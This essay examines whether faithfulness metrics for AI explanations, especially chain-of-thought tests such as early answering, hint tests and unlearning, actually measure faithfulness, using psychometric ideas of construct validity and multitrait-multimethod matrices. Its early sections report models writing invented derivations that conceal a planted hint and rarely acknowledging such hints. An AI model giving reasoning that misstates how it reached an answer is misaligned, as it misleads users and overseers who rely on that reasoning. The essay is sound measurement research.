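# Construct Validity of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Explanations

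## Faithfulness scores and the question of what they measure

An explanation of an AI model's output is faithful to the extent that it reflects the process that produced the output. A faithfulness metric is a procedure for scoring this property. Researchers use these metrics to compare explanation techniques and to judge whether a language model's written reasoning reflects why it answered as it did. Usually nobody knows the actual process, so researchers can't check directly whether the high scores went to the accurate explanations. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence. Since the 1950s they have used the term "construct validity" to discuss what evidence would justify reading a score as a measure of something that no one can observe.

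Faithfulness matters when people act on a model's stated reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. It also cites US law, which requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers increasingly use a model's written-out reasoning as an explanation too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that worked with such reasoning treated it as a way to interpret the model.

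### Faithful, convincing, correct

Much of the later work takes its vocabulary from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). The paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and points out that an explanation can have either without the other.

Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem whose prompt included a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in several steps that included some invented arithmetic and arrived at 4. An analysis of the model's internals found that these steps had little causal effect on the answer, which came from the hint. A reader skimming the derivation would have assumed that the model got its answer this way. A faithful explanation would have been "the prompt gave the answer as 4", which does not show how to solve the problem.

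Whether the answer is correct is another separate matter. If 4 had been the right answer, the derivation would have been no more accurate an account of where the answer came from. A model can also give a correct answer that does not follow from its stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues mention a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then a few lines later uses the correct value of 13 without comment.

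For these reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to exclude both human judgments of an explanation's quality and human-supplied right answers. They are equally wary of judging faithfulness by how useful an explanation is. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

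They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the two differ. A user needs to know whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given model and task, which requires measuring degrees of faithfulness.

### What the metrics are applied to

One form of explanation, feature attribution, scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. For a text, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, represents the attribution as a list of scores, one per token (a word or piece of a word). For an image, the attribution is displayed as a heatmap. Some techniques compute the scores by masking tokens and observing how the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to tiny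 changes in the input. LIME, a widely used technique, fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single input. Researchers call an explanation a rationale if it picks out the important words without weighting them.

A concept explanation describes a model's output in terms of ideas rather than pieces of the input. It might attribute a restaurant's low predicted rating to complaints about the service, however the reviewer worded them.

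A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, so it can influence that answer. Models can also write an explanation after answering, but this explanation cannot have influenced the answer.

### How the metrics compute a score

The longest-established metrics delete parts of the input. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, observed that people could judge heatmaps by eye but had no objective measure of their quality. Their proposal was to disturb the regions of an image in the order in which the heatmap ranked them and to track the classifier's output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two scores for rationales in the same spirit. Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives its predicted class on input x,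 and r for the rationale:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x with r deleted)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If the probability is 0.90 on the full text, 0.30 without the rationale and 0.85 on the rationale alone, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency. An attribution ranks tokens but gives no cutoff for the important ones, so DeYoung and colleagues also compute each score for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the results. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve.

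DeYoung and colleagues report a case where plausibility and comprehensiveness rank two explanation methods differently. On film reviews, a model's attention weights (internal weights that govern how much each token counts) matched the passages marked by human annotators better than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a standard measure of agreement. LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, 0.187 to 0.129. DeYoung and colleagues considered this consistent with earlier findings that attention may be plausible without being faithful. The inference is reasonable, but it holds only if comprehensiveness measures faithfulness.

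For chains of thought, the most common approach is to alter the text and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four ways to do this. Early answering cuts the chain off partway and prompts the model for an answer. Adding mistakes puts an error into one sentence and lets the model continue from there. In both tests, an answer that never changes suggests that it was fixed beforehand and did not depend on the text. Paraphrasing rewords the beginning of the chain and is scored the opposite way, because a changed answer would suggest that the exact wording carried hidden information. Filler tokens replace the whole chain with dots, originally to test whether extra computing time alone explained the benefit of reasoning (the dots did not improve accuracy). Later users turned all four into graded scores.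 For example, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses the change in the model's prediction scores as well as whether the answer flips.

Hint tests resemble the trigonometry case. The experimenter plants a suggested answer in the prompt. If this hint changes the model's answer but the explanation never mentions it, the explanation counts as unfaithful. Barez and colleagues report one such experiment, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent; both models date from early 2025. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) point out that a model can hardly report an influence it does not recognise, and that somebody has to decide whether a given sentence counts as a mention.

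Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, a metric that needs no specially edited prompts. It uses Shapley values, a tool from game theory, to assign each input token its average effect on the output across many subsets of the other tokens. They compute these values once for the model's answer and once for its explanation, then compare the two patterns. The score is low if the answer depended on one phrase and the explanation on a very different one. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that ranges from −1 to +1.

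In a simulatability test, an outside predictor, either a person or a second model, tries to guess the output of the model being explained. The score is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. An explanation that reveals the answer will score well regardless of what happened inside the model.

None of the chain-of-thought metrics described so far changes the model itself. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) considers this a basic flaw of corruption tests, because a model may still use a fact stored in its parameters after that fact is removed from the text. The paper distinguishes contextual faithfulness, which experimenters test by changing the input or the reasoning text, from parametric faithfulness, which requires changing the knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

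Tutek and colleagues split a chain of thought into sentences, train a copy of the model to "unlearn" one sentence by making it less probable, and then ask the copy the same question without allowing a chain of thought. In the "hard" version of their metric, the chain counts as faithful if unlearning any single sentence changes the answer. The "soft" version scores each sentence by how much the original answer's probability falls. Because retraining could change answers by damaging the model in other ways, they check that the copy still gives the same answers to 20 other questions from the dataset and still performs normally on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on hard school-science questions, unlearning cut the probability of the target sentence by 43 per cent on average and left 98 per cent of the other answers unchanged.

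A changed answer under those conditions is fairly good evidence that the model was using the knowledge in the sentence. An unchanged answer is hard to interpret, because the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had a second valid route to the same answer, or the explanation may have been unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore call their score a lower bound. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that the metric applies only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought. Sun and colleagues observe that the metric also neglects anything that shaped the reasoning without appearing in it, as the planted 4 did.

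### Why nobody can check the scores directly

For ordinary models, there is no collection of explanations with known faithfulness, so researchers cannot test a faithfulness metric by checking its scores against one. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people cannot supply such a collection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need the explanation.

Some models seem to avoid this problem by using one component to select an excerpt and a second to make the prediction from that excerpt alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard such excerpts as faithful by construction, which is true for the second component. But the first component reads the whole input, and its reasons for choosing the excerpt remain obscure. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating every claim of built-in interpretability as unproven until someone has tested it.

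Access to the model's parameters also doesn't settle by itself whether an explanation is faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that no one has specified how much the computation behind an answer may differ from the computation behind its explanation before the explanation stops being faithful.

Each metric therefore checks an observable consequence that faithfulness ought to have, and relies on an assumption linking that consequence to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the literature up to 2020. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it makes similar decisions about them. The third, which deletion metrics rely on, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently.

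The third can fail when, for example, a review contains two damning sentences, either of which would be enough for a negative verdict. Deleting one does not change the verdict, so an explanation that correctly names that sentence as something the model relied on gets a comprehensiveness score near zero.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing tests of natural-language explanations, including CC-SHAP, measure self-consistency (whether a model's outputs agree with one another) rather than faithfulness. They accept that a faithful explanation would pass these tests, but an unfaithful one could pass too if the model produced its answer and its explanation by separate processes that happened to agree.

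### Construct validity

Psychologists were familiar with disputes over what a score measures by the middle of the last century. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Some tests had a clear criterion, as when an employer checks whether a test predicts good work by looking at the work people later do. A test of anxiety has no comparable criterion, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out what validation could mean for such tests.

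"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance." Faithfulness fits this definition if we replace people with explanations of a particular model. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. The evidence validates that interpretation, not the test itself: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, the same deletion score could be a valid measure of how sensitive a model is to certain words but a poor measure of whether an explanation is faithful.

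The evidence comes from what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, which is the set of relations that theory predicts between the construct, other constructs and observable things. At least some of these relations must involve observable things, or there is nothing to test.

Their example is an imaginary test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and that patients with anxiety disorders score highest of four diagnostic groups. X has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, so it is unlikely to measure ambition. The case for anxiety rests on all these results together, because none is conclusive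 alone.

In psychology, convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct, such as a new anxiety scale and an older one. Discriminant validity is the absence of strong correlation with measures of different constructs, such as anxiety and social class. A multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table for examining both at once. A faithfulness metric with convergent validity would agree with other faithfulness metrics that are built differently. To have discriminant validity, it would also need to avoid correlating strongly with how persuasive or long an explanation is, or how easy the question was.

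A network for faithfulness could also include other predictions. If an explanation correctly names the feature that decided an output, changing that feature should change the output. Polishing an explanation's prose without changing its content should not change its faithfulness score.

When such a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three diagnoses: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. Choosing among them takes judgement and some agreement about the construct. In their example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and another also includes repressed hostility, so evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness counts against the test for the first. Faithfulness researchers face the same problem, since Shanklin and colleagues show that common metrics can embody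 requirements that rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Validating a measure does not always require a perfect criterion. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted the earliest thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what they felt. Thermometer readings proved steadier than touch and fit into simpler physical laws, and eventually nobody would have corrected a thermometer by touch. Cronbach and Meehl call this bootstrapping and think it legitimate. A faithfulness metric might likewise be checked against crude cases at first and later become more reliable than those checks.

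Validity also comes in degrees, and it is sometimes possible to put rough bounds on it. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of the correlation is the share of variation the two tests have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound for the relevant share, which would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent. If faithfulness is likewise independent of explanation length, the correlation between a faithfulness score and length would give a lower bound for the irrelevant share of that score.

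In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that even among psychologists, few researchers follow the 1955 advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Reliable scores of the wrong thing

Researchers more readily report reliability, the consistency of scores when someone repeats the measurement or varies it slightly. A measure must be reliable, since scores that vary at random cannot track anything. But reliability is not sufficient for construct validity, and *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) lists confusing the two among psychology's persistent faults. For example, counting the words in an explanation is perfectly reliable, but the count does not measure faithfulness.

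Real cases are harder to spot. Cronbach and Meehl cite tests of "empathy" that scored people on how well they could predict a stranger's answers to a questionnaire after a brief meeting. A mathematical analysis of the scoring showed that the results depended on how test-takers tended to see people in general, so they could not be evidence of insight into the particular stranger. In another test, meant to measure reasoning about data, a good part of the score came from a habit of ticking "probably true" rather than "certainly true". Because such a habit is stable, it makes scores more consistent but worse as measures of reasoning.

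The corruption tests for chains of thought may have a similar problem. Lanham and colleagues ran two of these tests, early answering and adding mistakes, on eight multiple-choice tasks with one 175-billion-parameter model. The two scores ranked the tasks in the same order except for one neighbouring pair, which swapped places. Algebra word problems scored highest, at 0.44 and 0.52, and easy school science scored lowest, at 0.02 and 0.07. If the tests are treated as two slightly different versions of one measurement, this agreement is about as good a sign of reliability as one could hope for.

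Ranking the same eight tasks by the model's accuracy without written reasoning nearly reverses their order. That accuracy was 28 per cent on the algebra task and 96 per cent on the easy science task, and its rank correlation with either score across the eight tasks is about −0.9. Both scores may therefore largely measure how much the model needs written reasoning to answer correctly. Lanham and colleagues suggest a more favourable interpretation, that a model which cannot do a task without written reasoning has to rely on it, so its reasoning is more faithful on hard tasks. Results from eight tasks and one model are not enough to establish which interpretation is right.

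Whether a model relies on a text is a separate question from whether the text describes the model accurately. Parcalabescu and Frank object that where a chain of thought barely improves accuracy, the test cannot show whether the model is following the chain of thought or just the question. On an easy question, an accurate chain of thought and an invented one can both score close to zero.

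## The multitrait-multimethod matrix and agreement caused by shared methods

Two faithfulness metrics may agree because both track faithfulness, or because both delete text and record the same output. A single correlation cannot show which reason applies. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several constructs ("traits"), each in several ways ("methods"), and comparing all the resulting correlations.

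Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a "trait-method unit". An anxiety questionnaire, for example, combines questions about anxiety with a format that a questionnaire about ambition could also use. Some people tick "agree" whatever the question, so their scores on both questionnaires rise together. Shared method variance is the variation that two scores have in common because the same procedure produced them.

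Psychologists had suspected this problem since at least 1920, when E. L. Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality had a correlation of 0.63. He attributed this to a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every rating. His argument relied on common sense about how closely voice and intelligence should be related. With a multitrait-multimethod matrix, researchers can instead compare correlations within the data.

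### Four kinds of correlation

Suppose a researcher measures traits A and B by methods 1 and 2. This gives four scores: A1, A2, B1 and B2. The matrix contains the correlation between every pair of scores, plus each score's correlation with a repeat of itself. Campbell and Fiske sort the entries by what the two scores have in common:

| | Same method | Different methods |
|---|---|---|
| **Same trait** | Reliability, or "monotrait-monomethod" (A1 with a repeat of A1) | Validity, or "monotrait-heteromethod" (A1 with A2) |
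| **Different traits** | "Heterotrait-monomethod" (A1 with B1) | "Heterotrait-heteromethod" (A1 with B2) |

They then set out four criteria:

1. The validity correlations should be significantly different from zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each validity correlation should be higher than the correlations, in its row and column, between scores that share neither trait nor method.
3. A score should correlate more highly with a different method's measure of the same trait than with the same method's measures of other traits.
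4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods the researcher uses. If A is closer to B than to C in one part of the matrix, it should be closer to B in the others.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity and the rest concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed the second, though they admit it may seem "so minimal and so obvious as to not need stating". They thought failure on the third was probably typical of research on individual differences.

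Method variance makes two traits correlate more strongly when the same method measures both. In Campbell and Fiske's invented example matrix, traits A and B correlate 0.51 when method 1 measures both, but 0.22 when method 1 measures A and method 2 measures B. The traits are the same, so if the tests are about equally reliable, the difference must come from the method.

### Courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive

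One of the real matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected comes from a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey. Schoolchildren rated one another on four traits, and a word-association test was supposed to measure the same four.

| Trait | Reliability of peer rating | Reliability of association test | Peer rating with association test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Honesty | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
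| Poise | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| School drive | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Within the peer ratings, correlations between different traits ranged from 0.63 to 0.78. Peer ratings for honesty correlated 0.78 with peer ratings for school drive, but only 0.12 with honesty scores on the other test. Only school drive had a validity correlation (0.16) higher than every comparison value in its row and column. The peer ratings would have seemed excellent measures to anyone who saw only their reliabilities.

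A test can also fail by correlating too strongly with measures of something else. Three subtests of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, but between 0.29 and 0.40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used a different type of task. The three subtests therefore did not measure social intelligence as something separate from general mental alertness.

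Campbell and Fiske say they did not pick out shockingly bad examples, although they did not search the literature exhaustively. The best data they could find came from an assessment of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, whom staff, teammates and the trainees themselves rated on 22 traits. Assertiveness did well, with validity correlations of 0.71 between staff and teammates and 0.46 between teammates and self, although the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making their own. But trainees' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated 0.48 with teammates' ratings of their *talkativeness*, slightly more than with teammates' ratings of their assertiveness.

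### Similar and dissimilar methods

Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between two attempts by methods that are as different as possible. Giving the same test twice in a row is near the reliability end. Comparing two halves of one test is slightly closer to validity because the questions differ, and comparing dissimilar subtests is closer still.

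The early-answering and adding-mistakes tests of Lanham and colleagues both alter the reasoning text, so agreement between them is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. Agreement between either test and one that doesn't alter the text would be stronger evidence of validity.

### What a correlation is made of

A simple model shows how a shared method produces agreement. Brannick, Chan and colleagues (2010), in *What is Method Variance and How Can We Cope With It?*, a panel discussion among organisational psychologists, give a version in which each score is a weighted sum:

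score = t × trait + m × method effect + error

If the trait, the method effect and the score each have a variance of 1, and the trait, method effect and error are uncorrelated, then t² is the share of the score's variance that comes from the trait, m² is the share from the method, and random error makes up the rest.

To find the correlation between two scores, multiply their two sums together and average over all the people (or explanations) measured. Any product of a trait and a method effect averages to zero, as does any product involving an error. Two terms remain:

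correlation = t₁t₂ × (correlation between the traits) + m₁m₂ × (correlation between the methods)

If the two scores measure the same trait, the correlation between the traits is 1. The same goes for methods.

Suppose the trait accounts for 0.25 of the variance in every score, the method for 0.49 and error for 0.26, so that t is 0.5 and m is 0.7. Suppose also that the traits correlate at 0.2 and the methods are uncorrelated.

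| What the two scores share | Trait part | Method part | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait and method | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Trait only | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Method only | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

A researcher who compared two near-copies of one metric would get a correlation of 0.74 and might report it as validation, although only a third of that agreement comes from the trait. The validity correlation of 0.25 is well above 0.05, and with 62 or more explanations it would be significantly different from zero at the usual 5 per cent level. But the matrix fails the third criterion, because scores for different traits correlate 0.54 when they share a method, more than twice as high as scores for the same trait by different methods.

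In general, passing requires t² × (1 − correlation between the traits) to be greater than m². Here the left-hand side is 0.20, so m², the method's share, would have to fall from 0.49 to below 0.20.

If the two methods instead correlate at 0.5, every correlation between scores from different methods rises by 0.49 × 0.5, or 0.245. The validity correlation rises from 0.25 to about 0.50, although the trait accounts for no more of the variance in the scores. Two scores with the same method variance and no trait variance would still correlate at 0.245.

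The comparison value for scores that share neither trait nor method also rises, from 0.05 to about 0.30, and stays 0.20 below the validity correlation. Campbell and Fiske concluded that in practice researchers can perhaps hope only for evidence of *relative* validity, meaning agreement beyond what shared methods would produce. They also warned that a comparison value of zero does not prove that the methods are independent, because a negative correlation between the traits could cancel a positive one between the methods.

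### A matrix for explanations

The hypothetical matrix below is adapted to chains of thought. Its traits are faithfulness, plausibility and answer correctness, and each row of the underlying data is one question with the model's chain of thought and answer.

| | Text perturbation | Language-model judge | Parameter change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faithfulness** | Corrupt steps in the chain and record how far the probability of the answer falls | Ask how accurately the chain reflects the way the model reached its answer | Make the model unlearn each step and record how far the probability of the answer falls |
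| **Plausibility** | Corrupt the same steps and record how far readers' confidence in the chain falls | Ask how convincing the chain is | Make a second model, acting as reader, unlearn each step and record how far its confidence in the chain falls |
| **Answer correctness** | Reword the question several times and record the share of right answers | Ask whether the answer is right, without supplying the answer key | Make copies of the model unlearn unrelated facts and record the share that still answer correctly |

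Nine measures give nine reliabilities and 36 other correlations. Nine of the 36 are validity correlations, nine are between different traits measured by the same method, and 18 are between measures that differ in both trait and method. Only three of the validity correlations are for faithfulness, and these matter most here.

Some cells of the matrix are harder to fill than others. For instance, a retrained reader model's confidence is an awkward measure of plausibility, and Campbell and Fiske ask that every method be appropriate to the trait, which may rule this one out. Answer correctness is easier to measure because it can be checked against an answer key. A researcher can use the key to see how far the judge's marks for correctness are off, and whether those errors follow its marks for plausibility.

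Campbell and Fiske also recommend including at least two theoretically independent traits to make the matrix easier to interpret. The trigonometry problem with the planted answer showed that faithfulness and correctness are separable, but they can still be correlated. For example, a model might describe its reasoning more accurately on questions it can solve.

Passing the criteria would show only that faithfulness is distinct from the other traits in the matrix. Campbell and Fiske point out that nobody can show that a measure differs from *all* other traits. A faithfulness metric that is clearly distinct from plausibility might still measure question difficulty or the length of the chain.

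Questions that produce a narrow range of explanations also lower the correlations. The unlearning metric of Tutek and colleagues applies only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought. If this restriction excludes most cases in which the model depends heavily on its written reasoning, the metric could look less valid than it is.

If text perturbation and parameter change did not correlate at all for faithfulness, Campbell and Fiske's account would give three possible explanations. Both methods might be inadequate, or one of them might measure a different trait. Or faithfulness might not be a single property, and reliance on the written text and reliance on stored knowledge might vary separately. Campbell and Fiske thought such a failure could be a reason to revise the concept rather than abandon the test.

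### Where explanation scores share a method

The most obvious source of shared method variance is a common perturbation. If two metrics use the same damaged texts, an awkward deletion that happens to confuse the model will move both scores. Campbell and Fiske describe the same flaw in a personality inventory that scored single questions on several scales. This gave the scales correlated errors, and two of the scales correlated at 0.90. Their remedy was to write more questions and count each on only one scale. For explanation metrics, the equivalent would be to use a fresh set of perturbations for each score.

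Two metrics may also share a readout, the quantity the experimenter records after the intervention. Text perturbation and unlearning are very different interventions, but in the table above both record how far the probability of the answer falls. If the model was unsure of the answer, that probability will move easily under either intervention. Treating the two as independent methods is therefore risky, which is a practical reason to consider the case in which methods correlate at 0.5.

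A shared readout can also hide agreement. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores of DeYoung and colleagues both start from p(x), the probability on the full text, so variation in p(x) moves the two scores in the same direction. Faithfulness should move them in opposite directions, and the shared term therefore weakens the negative correlation that would show convergence. Brannick and colleagues mention a similar effect in questionnaires that mix positively and negatively worded questions.

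The third common source is the judge. One language model asked to rate both faithfulness and plausibility may give fluent chains high marks for both. A study of group behaviour that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed suggests that how the experimenter asks could matter a great deal. When observers rated participants' popularity and "expansiveness" (roughly, liking many people) in one rating task, the two ratings correlated 0.84 in one setting and 0.73 in another. When participants supplied the same two measures about one another through separate tasks, the correlation was 0.47. Using a separate prompt for each trait might lower the correlation between a judge's scores, though the same model would still produce both.

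What counts as method variance depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A model's sensitivity to damaged text adds method variance to a faithfulness metric, but it is the trait that someone studying robustness wants to measure.

### Correcting for unreliability

Random error weakens correlations, so two noisy measures of the same trait can look unrelated. The usual correction for attenuation, as psychologists call this weakening, estimates what the correlation would be without the error:

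corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Schmitt and Stults report in *Methodology Review* that researchers soon proposed applying this correction to the whole multitrait-multimethod matrix, because one unreliable test can make the other tests appear to contain more method variance than they do.

The word-association test in the schoolchildren's matrix was very unreliable, so the concern is fair. Correcting for this raises the correlation between the two measures of honesty from 0.12 to 0.22, but it also raises the correlation between peer-rated honesty and peer-rated school drive from 0.78 to 0.92. Unreliability was part of the problem, but correcting for it does not show that either measure is valid.

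The correction does not remove method variance because the reliability estimate usually counts it as reliable variance. When a researcher repeats a measurement by the same method, the method effect repeats too. In the worked example with unrelated methods, every score has a reliability of 0.74, so the correction divides every correlation by 0.74.

| What the two scores share | Observed | Corrected | True correlation between the traits |
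|---|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Method only | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

For scores that share only a method, the correction makes the estimate worse. Brannick and colleagues give a formula that would recover the right value by subtracting the method part and then dividing by the trait part, which gives (0.54 − 0.49) ÷ 0.25, or 0.20. But to use it, a researcher must already know the sizes of both parts, which a study with a single method cannot provide.

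The opposite error appears in the first row of the table, where two measures of the same trait seem to have little in common even after correction. Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024) warn in *Common Method Bias* that this happens whenever method variance has inflated the reliabilities. Averaging a faithfulness metric over more random seeds would have the same limitation, because it reduces the error share but not the method share.

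### Separating trait from method

The simplest way to estimate how much each source contributes to a correlation is subtraction. Schmitt and Stults describe a 1980 study by King and colleagues in which five raters judged performance on four dimensions. Ratings that shared neither rater nor dimension correlated 0.29 on average, which the researchers treated as a general component common to all ratings. The average correlation was 0.52 for ratings by the same rater on different dimensions, so the rater's halo accounted for the extra 0.23. It was 0.42 for ratings of the same dimension by different raters, which left 0.13 for the dimension.

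In the worked example, subtraction recovers the method share of 0.49 exactly when the methods are uncorrelated. When the methods correlate at 0.5, it gives an estimate of about 0.25, half the true share. The other half is counted in the general component, where it can't be distinguished from real overlap between the traits.

Campbell and Fiske found this ambiguity in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used verbal and pictorial questions. A general component accounted for 61 per cent of the systematic variance. It might have come from real competence, gained for example by working in industry, or from the multiple-choice format that both kinds of question used. They thought nobody could interpret it without adding more dissimilar methods and more independent traits.

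Confirmatory factor analysis tries to separate trait and method effects more finely. The researcher specifies in advance that each score depends on one trait factor and one method factor, both unobserved, and software finds the weights that best reproduce the observed correlations. Schmitt and Stults preferred this approach to the alternatives because it gives estimates for each measure and tests whether the model fits. But with three traits and three methods, the full model must estimate 42 unknowns from only 45 distinct values.

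Attempts to estimate the model also often fail. Schmitt and Stults report solutions with standardised weights above 1, measures with apparently no random error, and enormous standard errors. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also reports negative variances and estimation runs that never converge. These failures occur even with data simulated to fit the model.

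The worked example shows one reason. Its four kinds of correlation, with the methods correlated at 0.5, are 0.74, 0.495, 0.54 and 0.295. A second set of assumptions reproduces all four:

| | Actual values | Alternative that fits equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Trait share of each score | 0.25 | 0.495 |
| Method share of each score | 0.49 | 0.245 |
| Correlation between the traits | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Correlation between the methods | 0.50 | 0 |

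In this example, no amount of data of the same kind could distinguish between the two columns. Real measures have unequal weights, which can help, but the estimates may still be unstable. A common fix is to assume that the methods are uncorrelated. This makes the software run more smoothly, but here it would nearly double the apparent trait share. The assumption would be hard to defend for text perturbation and unlearning, because they share a readout.

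Analysts can also disagree about which factors to include. Jöreskog analysed the clinical trainees' ratings and kept all five traits in Campbell and Fiske's extract. Boruch and Wolins included a general factor in their model of the same data and found only four distinguishable traits. They doubted "cheerful", whereas Campbell and Fiske had doubted "unshakable poise".

Marsh and colleagues estimate one factor for each combination of trait and method, instead of separate trait and method factors. They measure each combination with several indicators, such as three questions about enjoyment of physics. This removes random error and rarely runs into estimation problems. They then apply Campbell and Fiske's criteria to the correlations between these factors. The criteria were originally checked by eye, so they add standard errors and significance tests for the differences between groups of correlations.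 They also treat traits and methods symmetrically, because what one study calls a method may be of interest in its own right.

Their demonstration uses data on 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries. The "methods" are five school subjects, and the traits are academic self-concept, two kinds of motivation, aspirations and achievement. The same trait correlated 0.43 on average across subjects, compared with 0.15 for different traits in different subjects. However, the same-trait average was only 0.04 higher than the average for different traits in the *same* subject. Achievement scores in different subjects correlated between 0.68 and 0.82, so there was little sign that the tests measured achievement in each subject separately.

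Removing random error in this way does not remove method variance, because all the indicators of a given trait-method combination use the same method. In the worked example, the procedure would give the same correlations as the correction for unreliability, 0.34 for the same trait measured by different methods and 0.73 for different traits measured by the same method. Its advantage is that it reports both correlations and tests the difference between them. For explanation metrics, the indicators might be different ways of corrupting a chain.

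Marsh and colleagues also tested whether the effects of trait and subject add together, as the standard factor models assume, and found that they do not. Schmitt and Stults describe similar, earlier evidence from Campbell and O'Connell, who found that sharing a method raised the correlation most between traits that were already related. If language-model judges behave this way, using the same judge could greatly inflate the correlation between faithfulness and plausibility scores without doing the same for faithfulness and correctness scores.

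### How large the effects are

Psychologists disagree about how much method variance matters. Podsakoff and colleagues assemble seven analyses that used factor models to divide the variance of published measures. On average, traits accounted for 41 per cent of the variance, methods for 24 per cent and random error for 33 per cent. The method share ranged from 18 to 32 per cent, so the 49 per cent in the worked example is severe by psychological standards.

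Paul Spector, a member of the panel in Brannick and colleagues, calls method variance "an urban legend". He argues that if using questionnaires were enough to inflate correlations, all questionnaire measures would correlate with one another, yet many have correlations near zero. Spector accepts that biases exist but attributes them to particular combinations of method and construct. The near-zero correlations are good evidence against a uniform effect but weaker evidence against method effects in general because, as Campbell and Fiske noted, opposing influences can cancel.

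Some of the figures Podsakoff and colleagues collect fit Spector's more specific claim. In data from 164 manufacturing plants, method accounted for 4 per cent of the variance in ratings of price and 25 per cent in ratings of product quality. James Conway, another panellist, thinks existing estimates are questionable because the models that produced them have problems. A single average would be a poor guide to the method variance in a new kind of measure, such as a faithfulness metric.

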